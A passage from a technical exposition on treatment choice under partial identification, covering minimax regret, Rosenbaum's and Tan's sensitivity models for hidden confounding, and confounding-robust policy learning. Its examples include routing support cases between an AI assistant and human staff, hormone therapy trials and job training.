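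Montiel Olea and colleagues use the same rule to calculate how large the bias limit can get before a positive estimate stops supporting full adoption. The usual answer is the size of the estimate, because the estimated bounds reach zero at that point. Under the least-randomising rule, an estimate of one standard error supports full adoption up to a bias limit of 1.46 standard errors, and an estimate of two standard errors supports it up to 2.10. A policy maker who waits for the estimated bounds to exclude zero is therefore more cautious than this rule.

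Qiu and Stoye apply the one-estimate version to a subsidy for university students in Colombia. The government was considering raising the ability score required for eligibility, but the data identified the subsidy's effect only for students at the existing cut-offs. The estimates implied that a higher cut-off would lose about $6,350 per affected student, with a standard error of about $1,100. For a small increase with a bias limit of $974, the rule follows the estimate's sign and rejects the change. With a limit of $2,921, the rule allows hedging but still rejects the change because the estimated bounds are entirely negative. For the largest increase, a limit of $8,158 gives an 11% chance of raising the cut-off, and $12,237 gives 24%. Qiu and Stoye acknowledge that their choice of smoothness limits, which determine these figures, is ad hoc.

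None of these rules requires stronger evidence to adopt the new policy than to keep the old one. When k is small, an estimate a tenth of a standard error above zero is enough for full adoption. A developer who thinks an AI system's mistakes of action are worse than its mistakes of omission has to give mistakes of action extra weight in the measure of regret.

### Squared regret

The sharp threshold at 1.25 standard errors depends on measuring regret in proportion to the loss. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, whose work Qiu and Stoye cite, instead use the average of squared regret, which gives large mistakes extra weight. A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose the policy is either good or bad by the same amount, and the data put the probability that it is good at p. If a share a receives it, expected squared regret is proportional to

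p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a²,

which is smallest at a = p. With ordinary regret, the best choice is all or nothing unless p is exactly one half. With squared regret, the policy maker hedges whenever there is any doubt, even without any bias. This may suit someone who fears large losses, but it also means splitting cases when the only problem is a noisy estimate.

### Averaging over what the data identify

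Christensen and colleagues let P stand for everything that unlimited data would reveal, such as the true effects in the other countries. For each value of P, they calculate each action's largest regret over the identified set. They then average that regret over the values of P that the data make plausible, using a Bayesian posterior or the bootstrap, which re-estimates P from many resampled datasets. They choose the action with the lowest average. Because the method takes the worst case over the quantities that the data never identify, it needs no prior for them.

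For two actions without splitting, the rule adopts the policy if the average of

max(upper bound, 0) + min(lower bound, 0)

is at least zero. A simpler plug-in rule calculates this sum once, from the estimated bounds. The two can disagree when the bounds have kinks. Christensen and colleagues use 14 randomised trials of job training to decide whether to offer a programme to young men in Germany. The lower bound is the highest of 14 numbers, and the top two, from an American and a Brazilian study, are −0.319 and −0.330. The trials' average standard error is 0.034, so either could really be the higher. Averaging takes this into account and raises the lower bound, because the higher of two noisy numbers tends to exceed both of their means. The averaged rule recommends the programme and the plug-in rule does not.

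That correction makes the rule less cautious. The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, as with the lucky repair scripts, and averaging over simulated values raises it further. Christensen and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal on average across the possible true values of P near any given point, which is a different aim from keeping the estimated lower bound below the truth. A developer who wants a safe lower bound would adjust it downwards.

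The method also loses the protection that comes from splitting. With a single estimate and symmetric bounds, it follows the sign of the estimate however large k is. In the country example, if only the nearer country is used, its largest expected regret would be 12.5 instead of 9.4. But the method works with complicated bounds and non-normal data. Exact minimax-regret rules are available for only a few kinds of problem, and Montiel Olea and colleagues point out that finding minimax solutions is computationally intractable in general.

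Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, extend the theory to data that are only approximately normal and to asymmetric bounds. Their approximation lets the bounds shrink at the same rate as the standard error, so that sampling error and partial identification both still matter in the limit, but they stress that real bounds do not shrink this way. When the log is so large that sampling error is tiny compared with the width of the bounds, they recommend a simpler option, which is to put the estimated bounds into the population formula for minimax regret. This is consistent with Christensen and colleagues, whose case against plug-in rules concerns losses that shrink with the standard error.

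### Do many optimal rules weaken the case for minimax regret?

Minimax regret is appealing partly because it replaces a tuned coefficient with a stated principle. But if the principle allows infinitely many rules, the developer still has to choose among them. In the country example, the least-randomising rule and Yata's rule can differ by almost 10 percentage points on the same data. A similar problem arose with finite data alone, where worst-case regret barely distinguished between the pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules that Xiao and colleagues compared.

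Montiel Olea and colleagues reply that someone whose preferences are fully captured by minimax regret should be indifferent between the optimal rules. They concede that having several optimal rules makes recommendations harder to explain, and that people may reasonably prefer some of these rules to others. One way to choose is to compare the rules' largest regret separately for each possible true effect in the nearer country. If that effect is 30, the effect at home must be between 11.25 and 48.75, so the policy helps. Yata's rule still withholds it from about 2% of people on average, which makes its largest regret 1.1, compared with 0.003 for the least-randomising rule. In this example, the least-randomising rule does better at every possible effect in the nearer country except zero, where the two rules are equal.

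This comparison is a good reason to prefer the least-randomising rule, and the choice does not affect the worst-case guarantee, so having many optimal rules is a modest objection. A more serious one is that the criterion depends only on a rule's hardest case, even when the data have made that case very unlikely, as the conflicting estimates from the two countries showed. Lim and Park's remedy addresses this by applying minimax regret only to the states that remain credible after the data arrive.

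For the support company, the bias limit matters more than the choice between these rules. Raising it from 15 to 35 points lowers B's share from 100% to 79% under the least-randomising rule, and from 95% to 76% under Yata's. The company cannot get that limit from the log, so it needs to state the limit in terms that people who know how staff routed the cases can judge.

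## Limits on the strength of hidden confounding

The support company can state a limit on hidden confounding as the most that an unrecorded factor could have changed the odds that a case went to the assistant (B) instead of a person (A). Statisticians call this kind of assumption a sensitivity model. It is weaker than assuming that past routing was as good as random but stronger than assuming nothing, which Kallus and Zhou consider highly conservative.

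### Two ways to limit confounding

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so B's recorded propensity of 0.4 corresponds to odds of 0.67. Rosenbaum's model, which dates from 1987, compares two cases that look alike in the log. If x is what the log records and u and u′ are two values of a hidden factor, the model assumes

1/Γ ≤ odds(B | x, u) / odds(B | x, u′) ≤ Γ.

Yadlowsky, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors*, favour this model because it is equivalent to a familiar regression, in which the log odds are some function of x plus a contribution from the hidden factor that can vary by at most ln Γ.

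Tan's marginal sensitivity model, from 2006, compares a case's true propensity with its recorded one:

1/Λ ≤ odds(B | x, u) / odds(B | x) ≤ Λ.

Setting Λ to 1 rules out confounding, and letting it grow without limit brings back the no-assumption bounds. The model doesn't restrict how many hidden factors there are or what they measure. Because u can be the case's potential outcomes, the assumption only needs to limit how far routing differed between cases that would have turned out differently. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) credit this choice of u to Robins in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*.

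At the same value above 1, Tan's Λ allows more confounding than Rosenbaum's Γ. At Λ = 2, B's true propensity can be anywhere from 25% to 57%, which is a range of odds from 1/3 to 4/3. The odds for two look-alike cases can therefore differ by a factor of four, which is the difference that Γ = 4 allows. Zhao and colleagues prove that confounding within Rosenbaum's limit Γ is always within Tan's limit Λ = Γ, because the recorded propensity is an average of the true ones and so lies between them. They also show that Tan's limit guarantees Rosenbaum's only if Λ is at most √Γ.

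The difference can change a decision. At Γ = 2, B would solve at least 66% of the support cases and A at most 61%, so B is certainly better. At Λ = 2, A could be ahead, as the calculation below shows. Readers also have to check which model a paper uses, because Γ denotes Tan's limit in some papers, including *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) and *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025).

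### From odds to weights

Inverse propensity weighting needs each case's true propensity e*, but the company knows only the recorded propensity e. Under Tan's model the odds of e* lie between 1/Λ and Λ times the odds of e. Since 1/e* equals 1 plus one over the odds of e*, the correct weight must lie between

1 + (1/e − 1)/Λ and 1 + Λ(1/e − 1).

At Λ = 2, the weight of a case that got B lies between 1.75 and 4, compared with the recorded weight of 2.5. For a case that got A, it lies between 1.33 and 2.33, compared with 1.67.

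Zhao and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights, which prevents success rates above 100%. Without this step, giving each of B's 3,000 solved cases the largest weight, 4, would make them count as 12,000 cases, when there were only 10,000. With a weight of 4 for solved cases and 1.75 for failures, B's highest possible success rate is 12,000/13,750, or 87%. Reversing the weights gives a lowest rate of 57%.

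These bounds are valid but still too wide, because they use impossible weights. A case with true propensity e* gets B with probability e* and has weight 1/e* if it does, so it contributes 1 to the total weight on average. The true weights on the 4,000 logged repairs must therefore add up to 10,000, apart from sampling error, but the weights that gave 87% add up to 13,750.

If the log records details of the cases, the weights have to add up correctly for every type of case. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) gives an example in which half of all people get a treatment whatever their recorded characteristic x. A true propensity of 1/3 for negative x and 2/3 for positive x would respect the limit Λ = 2, but it can't be right, because two thirds of the people with positive x would then appear as treated in the data, rather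 than half. In this example, making x a stronger predictor of the outcome can make the bounds of Zhao and colleagues wider than the sharp ones by any factor.

### The quantile solution

With this requirement in place, the sharp bounds have a simple form. To find B's highest success rate, the company gives the largest allowed weight to the best outcomes and the smallest to the rest. Suppose a share p of the cases gets the large weight. For the weights to average 1/e, p must satisfy

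pΛ + (1 − p)/Λ = 1, which gives p = 1/(Λ + 1).

The cut-off is therefore the Λ/(Λ + 1) quantile of the outcomes. At Λ = 2, the best third of outcomes gets the large weight when calculating the highest success rate, and the worst third gets it when calculating the lowest. The formula does not depend on the propensity, so the same quantile applies to every type of case.

For the support log at Λ = 2, the calculation runs as follows:

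1. B's highest rate. A third of the 4,000 repairs is 1,333 cases, all of them solved, and each counts 4 times. The other 2,667 count 1.75 times each, and 1,667 of those were solved. The weighted number of solved cases is 5,333 + 2,917 = 8,250, or 82.5%.
2. B's lowest rate. The worst third consists of all 1,000 failures and 333 solved cases. The solved cases now count for 1,333 + 4,667 = 6,000, or 60%.
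3. The same steps for A give a highest rate of 64% and a lowest rate of 44%.

When a log records many details, checking the weights against every combination of those details is impractical. Dorn and Guo prove that, for each bound, it is enough to check that the weights give the correct average for the relevant quantile of the outcome. The analyst has to estimate that quantile from the data, but for continuous outcomes and large samples, a poor estimate makes the bounds too wide, never too narrow.

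Under the formula for normally distributed outcomes, hidden confounding at Λ = 2 can move an estimated effect by about 0.55 standard deviations in either direction, where the standard deviation measures only the variation that the recorded details leave unexplained. If the log predicted outcomes perfectly, confounding could not move the estimate at all. Logging more about each case therefore makes a conclusion more robust, since it leaves fewer factors hidden and limits how far the remaining ones can move the estimate.

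### The support log under a limit

Repeating the calculation for other values of Λ shows how each rule's decision depends on the limit.

| Λ | Success rate of A | Success rate of B | B minus A, in points | B's share under minimax regret | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 75% | 20 | 100% | B |
| 1.5 | 47.7–61% | 67.5–80% | 6.5 to 32.3 | 100% | B |
| 1.8 | 45.2–63% | 63–81.7% | 0 to 36.4 | 100% | B |
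| 2 | 44–64% | 60–82.5% | −4 to 38.5 | 91% | B |
| 3 | 40.3–67% | 45–85% | −22 to 44.7 | 67% | B |
| 4.5 | 37.9–69% | 40–86.7% | −29 to 48.8 | 63% | B |
| 10 | 35.2–71.2% | 34.5–88.5% | −36.7 to 53.3 | 59% | A |
| No limit | 33–73% | 30–90% | −43 to 57 | 57% | A |

B is certainly at least as good as A up to Λ = 1.8, where B's lowest possible rate and A's highest are both 63%. Beyond that, the decision depends on the rule. At Λ = 2, B could be anywhere from 4 points worse than A to 38.5 points better, so under minimax regret about 91% of cases (38.5/42.5) go to B, and the largest possible regret is 3.6 points. Under maximin, every case goes to B until Λ reaches about 7.7, where B's lowest possible rate falls below A's lowest.

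The success rates of the sorted-routing world, 69% for A and 54% for B, are possible only if Λ is at least 4.5. A company that set Λ to exactly 4.5 and used maximin would still send every case to B and lose 15 points. With minimax regret, it would send 63% of cases to B and lose about 9 points. A correct limit on confounding makes the bounds valid but does not ensure that the chosen action is the better one.

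The table also ignores sampling error in the logged success rates. To account for it, Zhao and colleagues bootstrap the bounds and take outer percentiles of the results. In their simulations with 200 records, the resulting intervals were about as reliable as intended, except when some propensities were close to zero, which made the weights unstable.

### Can both extremes occur together?

The lowest possible value of B minus A combines B's lowest success rate with A's highest. The range for the difference would be wider than necessary if these two rates could not occur together, but at Λ = 2 they can. For example, 4,667 of the 10,000 cases could be easy and 5,333 hard, with staff sending 4/7 of the easy cases and 1/4 of the hard ones to the assistant. Both propensities are exactly at the limit, and the total sent to B is 4,000 cases, as in the log.

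Suppose also that people and the assistant both solve every easy case, but people solve 32.5% of the hard ones and the assistant solves 25%. The overall success rate is then 64% for a person (A) and 60% for the assistant (B). The assistant would have solved 3,000 of its 4,000 cases (2,667 easy and 1,333 hard), and people would have solved 3,300 of their 6,000 (2,000 easy and 4,000 hard), exactly as in the log.

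The other end of the range is also possible. Suppose the two groups and the routing are the same, but people solve none of the cases in the first group and 82.5% in the second, while the assistant solves 62.5% in the first and all of them in the second. This gives 44% for A and 82.5% for B, with the same log.

Dorn and Guo prove that under Tan's model, subtracting the bounds for the two actions always gives sharp bounds on the difference. They call this surprising because the corresponding result is not expected under Rosenbaum's model. For that model, Yadlowsky and colleagues found sharp bounds for each action, but needed an extra symmetry assumption about the potential outcomes to show that the bounds on the difference were sharp too.

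### Comparing hidden factors with recorded ones

Every value of Λ is consistent with the log, so analysts cannot find the right one by collecting more data. The most common way to choose a value is to compare hidden factors with recorded ones. Analysts leave out one recorded variable at a time, as if it were hidden, and measure how much this changes the odds of each action.

Suppose the support log covers two products with 5,000 cases each, and staff sent 50% of the cases about the first product to the assistant and 30% of those about the second. Leaving out the product would replace both figures with 40%, which changes the odds by a factor of up to 1.56. If the success rates were the same for both products, the bounds in the table would still hold. B would then certainly be better as long as no hidden factor changed the odds by more than the product did.

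That condition is a substantial assumption. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) explains that, under the marginal sensitivity model, the comparison requires a hidden factor to cause the same worst-case error in the weights as the recorded one. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) states that such benchmarks imply no particular bound on the actual confounder unless hidden and recorded variables are in some strong sense interchangeable.

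Recorded and hidden variables might be interchangeable if chance had decided which ones to record. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) models this case by treating the recorded variables as a random draw from a finite list. In that model, a measure of how much the hidden variables matter relative to the recorded ones should centre on 1, which makes 1 a fair benchmark, but an asymmetric measure can be systematically too high or too low. The variables in real logs are rarely chosen at random. For example, support software records the product because a form has a field for it, but leaves out the agent's impression that a case looks difficult, which may well have influenced the routing more.

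The choice of comparison matters as well. If the customer's first message usually names the product, leaving out the product alone changes very little, and it looks unimportant. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, therefore suggest leaving out groups of related variables. They also build the comparison into the model itself by assuming

unmeasured confounding ≤ Γ × measured confounding,

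where Γ has yet another meaning, the ratio of hidden to recorded influence. In one version they measure influence by the logarithm of an odds ratio. The odds for the two products differ by a factor of 2.3, so a hidden factor twice as strong could change the odds by 2.3², or 5.4.

This formulation accounts for the benchmark's sampling error, which earlier analyses usually ignored and which can make a conclusion look more or less robust. The choice of variables is still up to the analyst, and McClean and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst could select variables that make the Γ needed to overturn a result seem large.

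Λ also measures only a hidden factor's link to the action, but the factor causes bias only if it is linked to the outcome too. Other sensitivity models have a separate parameter for each link. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) applied one of these models to records of a software release and found that the recorded variables were rarely strongly linked to both the action and the outcome. A benchmark based on the action alone can therefore overstate the bias from a variable that strongly influenced routing but was only weakly linked to success.

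### Evidence from experiments and instruments

An experiment on some of the cases gives firmer evidence. Suppose the company chooses between A and B by coin toss for one product where a failed repair does little harm, and that product's past records show the same rates as the full log. If A solves 69% of cases in the experiment and B solves 54%, then, leaving sampling error aside, the product's records and the experiment are consistent only if Λ was at least 4.5 for that product. The 15-point difference alone would show only that Λ was at least 2.6, so checking each action separately can give a tighter bound.

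De Bartolomeis and colleagues turn this reasoning into a statistical test. They find the smallest limit on hidden confounding at which the bounds from observational data are compatible with the results of a randomised trial. They then compare it with the smallest limit at which the observational conclusion could be wrong. If the first is larger, they flag the study as too confounded to trust.

They tried the test on the hormone therapy studies described earlier, where epidemiologists had since identified a strong hidden confounder, the time since a woman started treatment. When the data included women who had taken hormones for up to 20 years, the conclusion about heart disease could fail at a limit of 1.16, and the trial implied confounding of at least 1.22, so the test flagged the study. With only new users, the figures were 1.017 and 1.009, and the test did not flag it. For stroke, the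 test flagged both versions, which fits experts' view that other confounders remain. These values are far below 2, so a default limit of 2 does not show what counts as strong confounding in a particular study.

Evidence from a trial can prove that a proposed limit is too small, but not that it is large enough, because confounding may cancel out on average and could be much stronger among people the trial did not cover. The trial's lower bound on the strength of confounding approaches the true strength only if the hidden factor carries full information about the potential outcomes. If the factor is unrelated to them, the lower bound falls to 1. Differences between the trial population and the population in the logged data that the recorded details don't explain could also look like confounding.

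The company no longer needs Λ for the product in the experiment, because it has measured the success rates directly. The lower bound is useful only if it carries over to something the experiment did not measure. Yadlowsky and colleagues give the example of a new drug whose main benefit has been measured in a trial. The gap between the trial and later observational data indicates how strong the confounding is, and an analyst might assume the same strength when studying rare side effects in the observational data. The support company could likewise use one product's value of Λ for another, if it has reason to think that staff sorted the cases in the same way.

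An instrument can also serve as a reference. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) study a job-training programme in which eligibility was random. They use eligibility as an instrument to bound the effect of training, then choose the smallest Λ at which the sensitivity model's lower bound is no higher than the instrument's.

This makes the two analyses equally cautious, but it does not measure confounding. In the earlier example with two managers, the instrument bounded B minus A between −37 and 53 points. Matching the lower bound requires a Λ of 10.5. That value is large because the instrument was weak, and it would be just as large with no confounding. The method is more sensible when the instrument is strong, though the company could then often use the instrument's bounds directly.

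### Reporting the value at which the decision flips

Instead of choosing a value for Λ, an analyst can report the smallest value at which the conclusion fails, often called the breakdown value. Cornfield and colleagues made the first formal argument of this kind in 1959. Ronald Fisher had suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers got more lung cancer. As Zhao and colleagues recount, Cornfield's group calculated that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the difference. Few people found that plausible, which strengthened the case against smoking even though no one had measured the hidden factor.

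For the support company, the breakdown value is 1.8 if it wants certainty that B is no worse than A, and 7.7 if it uses maximin. Minimax regret without splitting has no breakdown value here because it selects B at every Λ. B's largest possible lead over A always exceeds A's largest possible lead over B.

A breakdown value depends on the method used to compute the bounds as well as on the data. Yadlowsky and colleagues studied whether eating a lot of fish raises mercury in the blood, using survey data on 234 people who ate fish often and 873 who rarely did. With their method, the 95% confidence interval for the effect excluded zero even at Γ = e⁴, or about 55. With an older method based on matched pairs, the interval included zero at Γ = e³, or about 20. Both methods used the same data and sensitivity model, but the older one made the finding look less robust. Dorn and Guo make the same point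 about bounds that are not sharp, which may include zero at a small Λ because of the method rather than the evidence.

Yadlowsky and colleagues say that clinicians find it helpful to see results for several limits, since a single set of bounds suggests too much certainty about the strength of the confounding. This works well for a person who reads the study and then decides. An automated system has to act, so someone must eventually decide whether a limit of 1.8 is believable.

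### Is Λ a tuned coefficient under another name?

A sceptic can say that this approach gains nothing over pessimism penalties. The company's decision depends on a limit that the log does not determine, and a higher limit makes the system more cautious, just as a larger α does in conservative Q-learning. Hess and colleagues say that users can set the limit by domain knowledge or data-driven heuristics. A developer who wants to deploy the assistant everywhere could therefore choose a limit that allows it, such as 1.7, and call the result robust.

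The main reply is that Λ describes how cases were actually routed. A limit of 1.8 means that every kind of case had between a 27% and a 55% chance of going to the assistant, however it would have turned out, so at least 27% of the cases that a person would have failed to solve went to the assistant. In the sorted-routing world, only 13% of them did (400 of 3,100). Staff who remember how they divided the work can judge whether such a limit is plausible, and the company could ask experienced agents to reread a sample of old cases and assess how difficult each had looked. Nobody can judge in the same way whether α should be 0.4 or 0.5, because α does not describe the routing. Its effect also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a value that suits one task is little help in choosing one for another.

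An experiment can also refute a value of Λ, as the 4.5 in the example refutes 1.8, whereas a poor result from a tuned penalty shows only that another coefficient would have worked better.

This reply is convincing when the company argues for its limit from what it knows about the routing, preferably before it sees which policy each value would produce. It fails when a developer sets Λ to 2 because that value is conventional, or adjusts Λ until the policy looks reasonable. Even when the company argues well, evidence can show that the limit should be higher but can seldom show that it is high enough. The limit remains a judgement about people's past behaviour, although other people can examine it.

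How much the judgement matters depends on the decision rule. Under minimax regret, raising Λ from 1.8 to 3 reduces B's share from 100% to 67%, but raising it from 3 to 10 reduces the share by only another 8 points. Staff who agree that the sorting was substantial can therefore disagree widely about its strength without changing the decision much. Under maximin, the same disagreement doesn't affect the decision unless someone proposes a value above 7.7, which would move every case from the assistant to a person.

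## Learning a one-step policy under a confounding limit

If the log records details such as the product, the support company can learn a policy that treats different kinds of case differently. Suppose the log covers two products with 5,000 cases each, and staff sent 40% of each product's cases to the assistant (B) and the rest to a person (A). For the first product, B solved 85% of the cases it handled and A solved 50%. For the second, B solved 65% and A solved 60%. The totals are the same as before.

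Ordinary policy learning would choose B for every case because B has better logged results for both products. But at a confounding limit of Λ = 2, the sharp bounds on B's advantage are 16 to 49.5 points for the first product and −22.5 to 27.5 points for the second. Because the second range includes zero, we can tell from the log which action is better only for the first product.

Kallus and Zhou's method for this situation looks for a policy that does no worse than an existing one. It follows earlier work on safe policy improvement in reinforcement learning. In a 2016 paper, for example, Petrik and colleagues sought policies that beat a baseline across a range of possible environments. They did not consider confounding, and their range came from limited data, whereas the range in Kallus and Zhou's method remains however large the log grows.

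### The method step by step

1. Estimate the recorded propensity of each logged action, for instance by logistic regression. Its inverse is the record's usual weight.
2. Use Λ to set limits on each weight, which at Λ = 2 are again 1.75 and 4 for B, and 1.33 and 2.33 for A.
3. Take a candidate policy π and a baseline π₀, and give each record the score r = [π(t|x) − π₀(t|x)] · y. Here t is the logged action, x is what the log records about the case, and y is the loss (1 for a failure, 0 for a success).
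4. Within the limits, find the weights that make the candidate look worst. Kallus and Zhou treat this as the move of an imaginary adversary, who maximises the weighted average of r for each action, added up over the actions.
5. Adjust π to reduce this worst-case extra loss, find the worst weights again, and repeat.

The fourth step is fast because, for each action, the computer only has to sort the records by score and find a cut-off. The worst weights are the smallest allowed for records below the cut-off and the largest allowed for records above it. The fifth step is harder because the search can get stuck at a policy that is only locally best. In their simulations, Kallus and Zhou restarted the search 15 times and returned the baseline if every candidate might be worse than it.

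For example, a candidate policy might send the first product to B and the second to A, while the baseline sends everything to A. The two policies agree on the second product, so its records score zero. For the first product, the 300 failed repairs count against the candidate and the 1,500 failures by people count against the baseline. The adversary gives the failed repairs a weight of 4 and B's other 3,700 records a weight of 1.75, which makes the candidate's loss 1,200/7,675, or 15.6%. It gives the failures by people a weight of 1.33 and A's other 4,500 records a weight of 2.33, which makes the baseline's loss 2,000/12,500, or 16%. Even in this worst case, the candidate's loss is 0.4 percentage points lower.

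### The improvement guarantee

Kallus and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's true extra loss over the baseline is at most

worst-case estimate + (1/ν)(BK + 3) · √(2 ln(20/δ)/n)

when there are two actions. Here n is the number of records, B is the largest possible size of a loss, ν is the smallest true propensity, and K grows with the flexibility of the set of policies considered.

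If the confounding limit is correct, the adversary can choose the true weights, so the worst-case estimate of a policy's extra loss over the baseline is at least as high as the estimate with the true weights. If the baseline is one of the policies considered, the learner can choose it and get an extra loss of zero, so the minimised worst case is never above zero. The learned policy is therefore no worse than the baseline, up to sampling error. A worst-case estimate far enough below zero guarantees an improvement, even though the log does not identify the value of either policy.

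For the support log at Λ = 2, the true propensity could be as low as 25%, and the sampling term is at least 41 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with K set to zero. The theorem shows that this term shrinks to zero as the log grows, but at 10,000 cases it is too large for the guarantee to be useful to the company. The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases, so the learned policy could be worse for one group of customers.

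### How the baseline changes the answer

When the log identifies every policy's value, the choice of baseline doesn't affect which policy is best, because the same number is subtracted from every candidate's value. Under a confounding limit, the baseline's value varies from one possible world to another. The world in which a candidate compares worst with the baseline depends on where the two policies differ, so different baselines can lead to different policies.

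In their work on confounded policy learning, Jin and colleagues derive the best policy when the learner may consider any policy. This policy takes the better action wherever the bounds on the difference exclude zero and keeps the baseline's action everywhere else. The table shows the results of applying this rule and the others to the two products at Λ = 2.

| Rule | First product | Second product |
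|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | B | B |
| Gain over "everything to A" | B | A |
| Gain over "everything to B" | B | B |
| Gain over a random 40% to B | B | 40% to B |
| Minimax regret | B | 55% to B |
| Maximin | B | A |

Kallus and Zhou call their objective minimax regret, but they measure regret against one fixed policy. With J_M(π) as the value of policy π in possible world M, their learner solves

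max over π of min over M of [J_M(π) − J_M(π₀)],

whereas minimax regret in the usual sense compares each policy with the best one for world M. For the second product, B could be 27.5 points better than A. If A is the baseline, keeping A costs nothing under Kallus and Zhou's objective, because the baseline misses the same gain. Minimax regret counts the missed gain and sends 55% of these cases to B.

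Kallus and Zhou defend the asymmetry in medicine because a new treatment may be toxic, so doctors should not use it without strong evidence. The argument is weaker where neither action is riskier than the other, as with two ways of fixing a printer.

Current practice may be unavailable as a baseline if staff sort cases by an unrecorded impression of difficulty, because they aren't following a rule based on x and a random 40% share doesn't reproduce their judgement. Jin and colleagues therefore add current practice as a third option. The log already contains its results, so they need no bounds. For the support company's first product, staff routing solved 64% of cases and B would solve at least 76%, so switching to B gains at least 12 percentage points. For the second product, staff routing solved 62%, while A alone might solve only 48% and B alone only 45.5%, so the company would keep staff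 routing.

### The hormone replacement study

Kallus and Zhou tested their method on the Women's Health Initiative's two studies of hormone therapy, described earlier. They learned policies from the records of 48,458 women in the observational study, then checked them using data from 13,594 women in the randomised trial. Each woman in the trial had an even chance of receiving the therapy, so Kallus and Zhou could estimate how any policy would have performed there without bias from hidden confounders.

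The partly artificial outcome was a woman's systolic blood pressure, minus a fixed credit if she received the therapy. The credit represented known benefits such as relief from menopausal symptoms, and lower outcomes were better. Kallus and Zhou varied the credit from 0.5, where the therapy was mostly harmful, to 1.5, where it was mostly beneficial. The table gives the learned policies' gains in the trial over a baseline of treating nobody. Positive numbers mean improvement.

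| Credit for therapy | Λ = 1.05 | Λ = 1.13 | Λ = 1.20 | Λ = 1.28 | Λ = 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.10 | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 0.79 | −0.86 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.93 | −0.24 | −0.08 | 0.47 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 1.21 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.14 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 1.43 | 0.18 | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.51 | 0 |
| 1.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0 |

A limit of Λ = 1.05 assumes almost no confounding. At a credit of 0.93, the policy learned under that limit did harm, as did the two ordinary methods Kallus and Zhou tried, inverse propensity weighting and a machine-learning estimate of each woman's benefit. At Λ = 1.20, the robust policy gained 0.47. Where the robust method found moderate gains, it tended to treat younger women. This fits the medical explanation that hormones may slow early artery disease but worsen plaques that have already formed.

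When the therapy was mostly beneficial, ordinary weighting also beat the baseline, and the robust method's caution reduced its gains. At a credit of 1.50, the robust method gained 0.37 with a limit of 1.05 but nothing with a limit of 7.4.

The results support the method less firmly than the theorem suggests. The gains appeared only in a narrow range of limits, and at a credit of 1.43, the more cautious limit of 1.28 did 0.51 worse than treating nobody. If the limit of 1.28 was high enough, the theorem rules out harm apart from sampling error. The table lists no standard errors, so noise may explain part of the loss. The women in the two studies may also have differed, since the trial included few of the younger women whom the therapy might help.

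Kallus and Zhou used recorded characteristics as a benchmark for the limit. Most changed the odds of treatment by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, with a few exceptions such as age. They also propose a calibration plot, which shows the worst-case loss of a policy learned under one limit if a different limit is true. The policy learned at 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true limit was between 1.1 and 1.2. The policy learned at 1.14 remained safe up to 1.2 and gave up little benefit if there was less confounding. The plot helps a developer weigh the risk of setting the limit too low against the risk of setting it too high, but it cannot show which limit is true.

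### Sharper bounds

In the support example, the adversary's calculation guaranteed the candidate policy a gain of only 0.4 points, whereas the sharp bounds guarantee 16 points on half the cases, or 8 points overall. Kallus and Zhou describe their bounds as sharp, but Jin and colleagues and Hess and colleagues both dispute this. The gap between 0.4 and 8 points comes from the division in the fourth step. B's weights totaled 7,675 instead of 10,000, so dividing by that total had the same effect as raising the weight on each failed repair from 4 to 5.2, which is above the confounding limit the company had set.

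This can change the policy. If each product must go entirely to A or entirely to B, Kallus and Zhou's method sends every product to A at any limit above about 2.03. With sharp bounds, the first product goes to B until the limit reaches 3.3.

Hess and colleagues replace the adversary with a formula for the sharp worst average loss of each action in each kind of case. They then average these losses according to how often the policy takes each action. Their estimator has the lowest possible variance among unbiased ones, and it handles more than two actions. They also extend it to improvement over a baseline.

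Jin and colleagues add correction terms that cancel the first-order effect of errors in the estimated propensities and outcome quantiles. This lets analysts estimate those quantities with flexible tools such as random forests, whose estimates converge too slowly for the earlier method's guarantees to hold.

In their simulation, with 2,000 records and a true limit of about 4.5, the policy from ordinary learning treated 95% of people. As the assumed limit rose, the share treated fell steeply under Kallus and Zhou's method and gradually under the sharp version. The sharp version had its best average outcome at an assumed limit of 2.7, well below the true limit. A correct limit protects against the worst case the data allow, and the simulated case was less severe.

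### Job training and an instrument

Jin and colleagues applied their estimators to 9,223 applicants to an American job-training programme. Eligibility was random, but 2,118 eligible people did not take part and 43 ineligible people did, so motivation or childcare problems could have affected both participation and later earnings. The outcome was earnings over 30 months, minus the $1,216 cost of training. Policies could use only education and previous earnings.

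They set Λ with the instrument-matching method described earlier, requiring the sensitivity model to be at least as cautious as the instrument for 80% of applicants. This gave a Λ of 2.5 for gain over no training and 4.5 for maximin.

With no confounding allowed, the learned policy trained almost everyone. The gain rule trained almost no one once Λ reached 1.5. At Λ = 2, maximin selected people with at least 10.5 years of education and previous earnings below $35,144. Jin and colleagues present this as a useful targeting rule, but Λ = 2 is below both of their calibrated limits. At Λ = 2.5 and above, maximin trained only about 4.6% of applicants. D'Adamo's minimax-regret policy, which is based on the instrument, trained about 96%.

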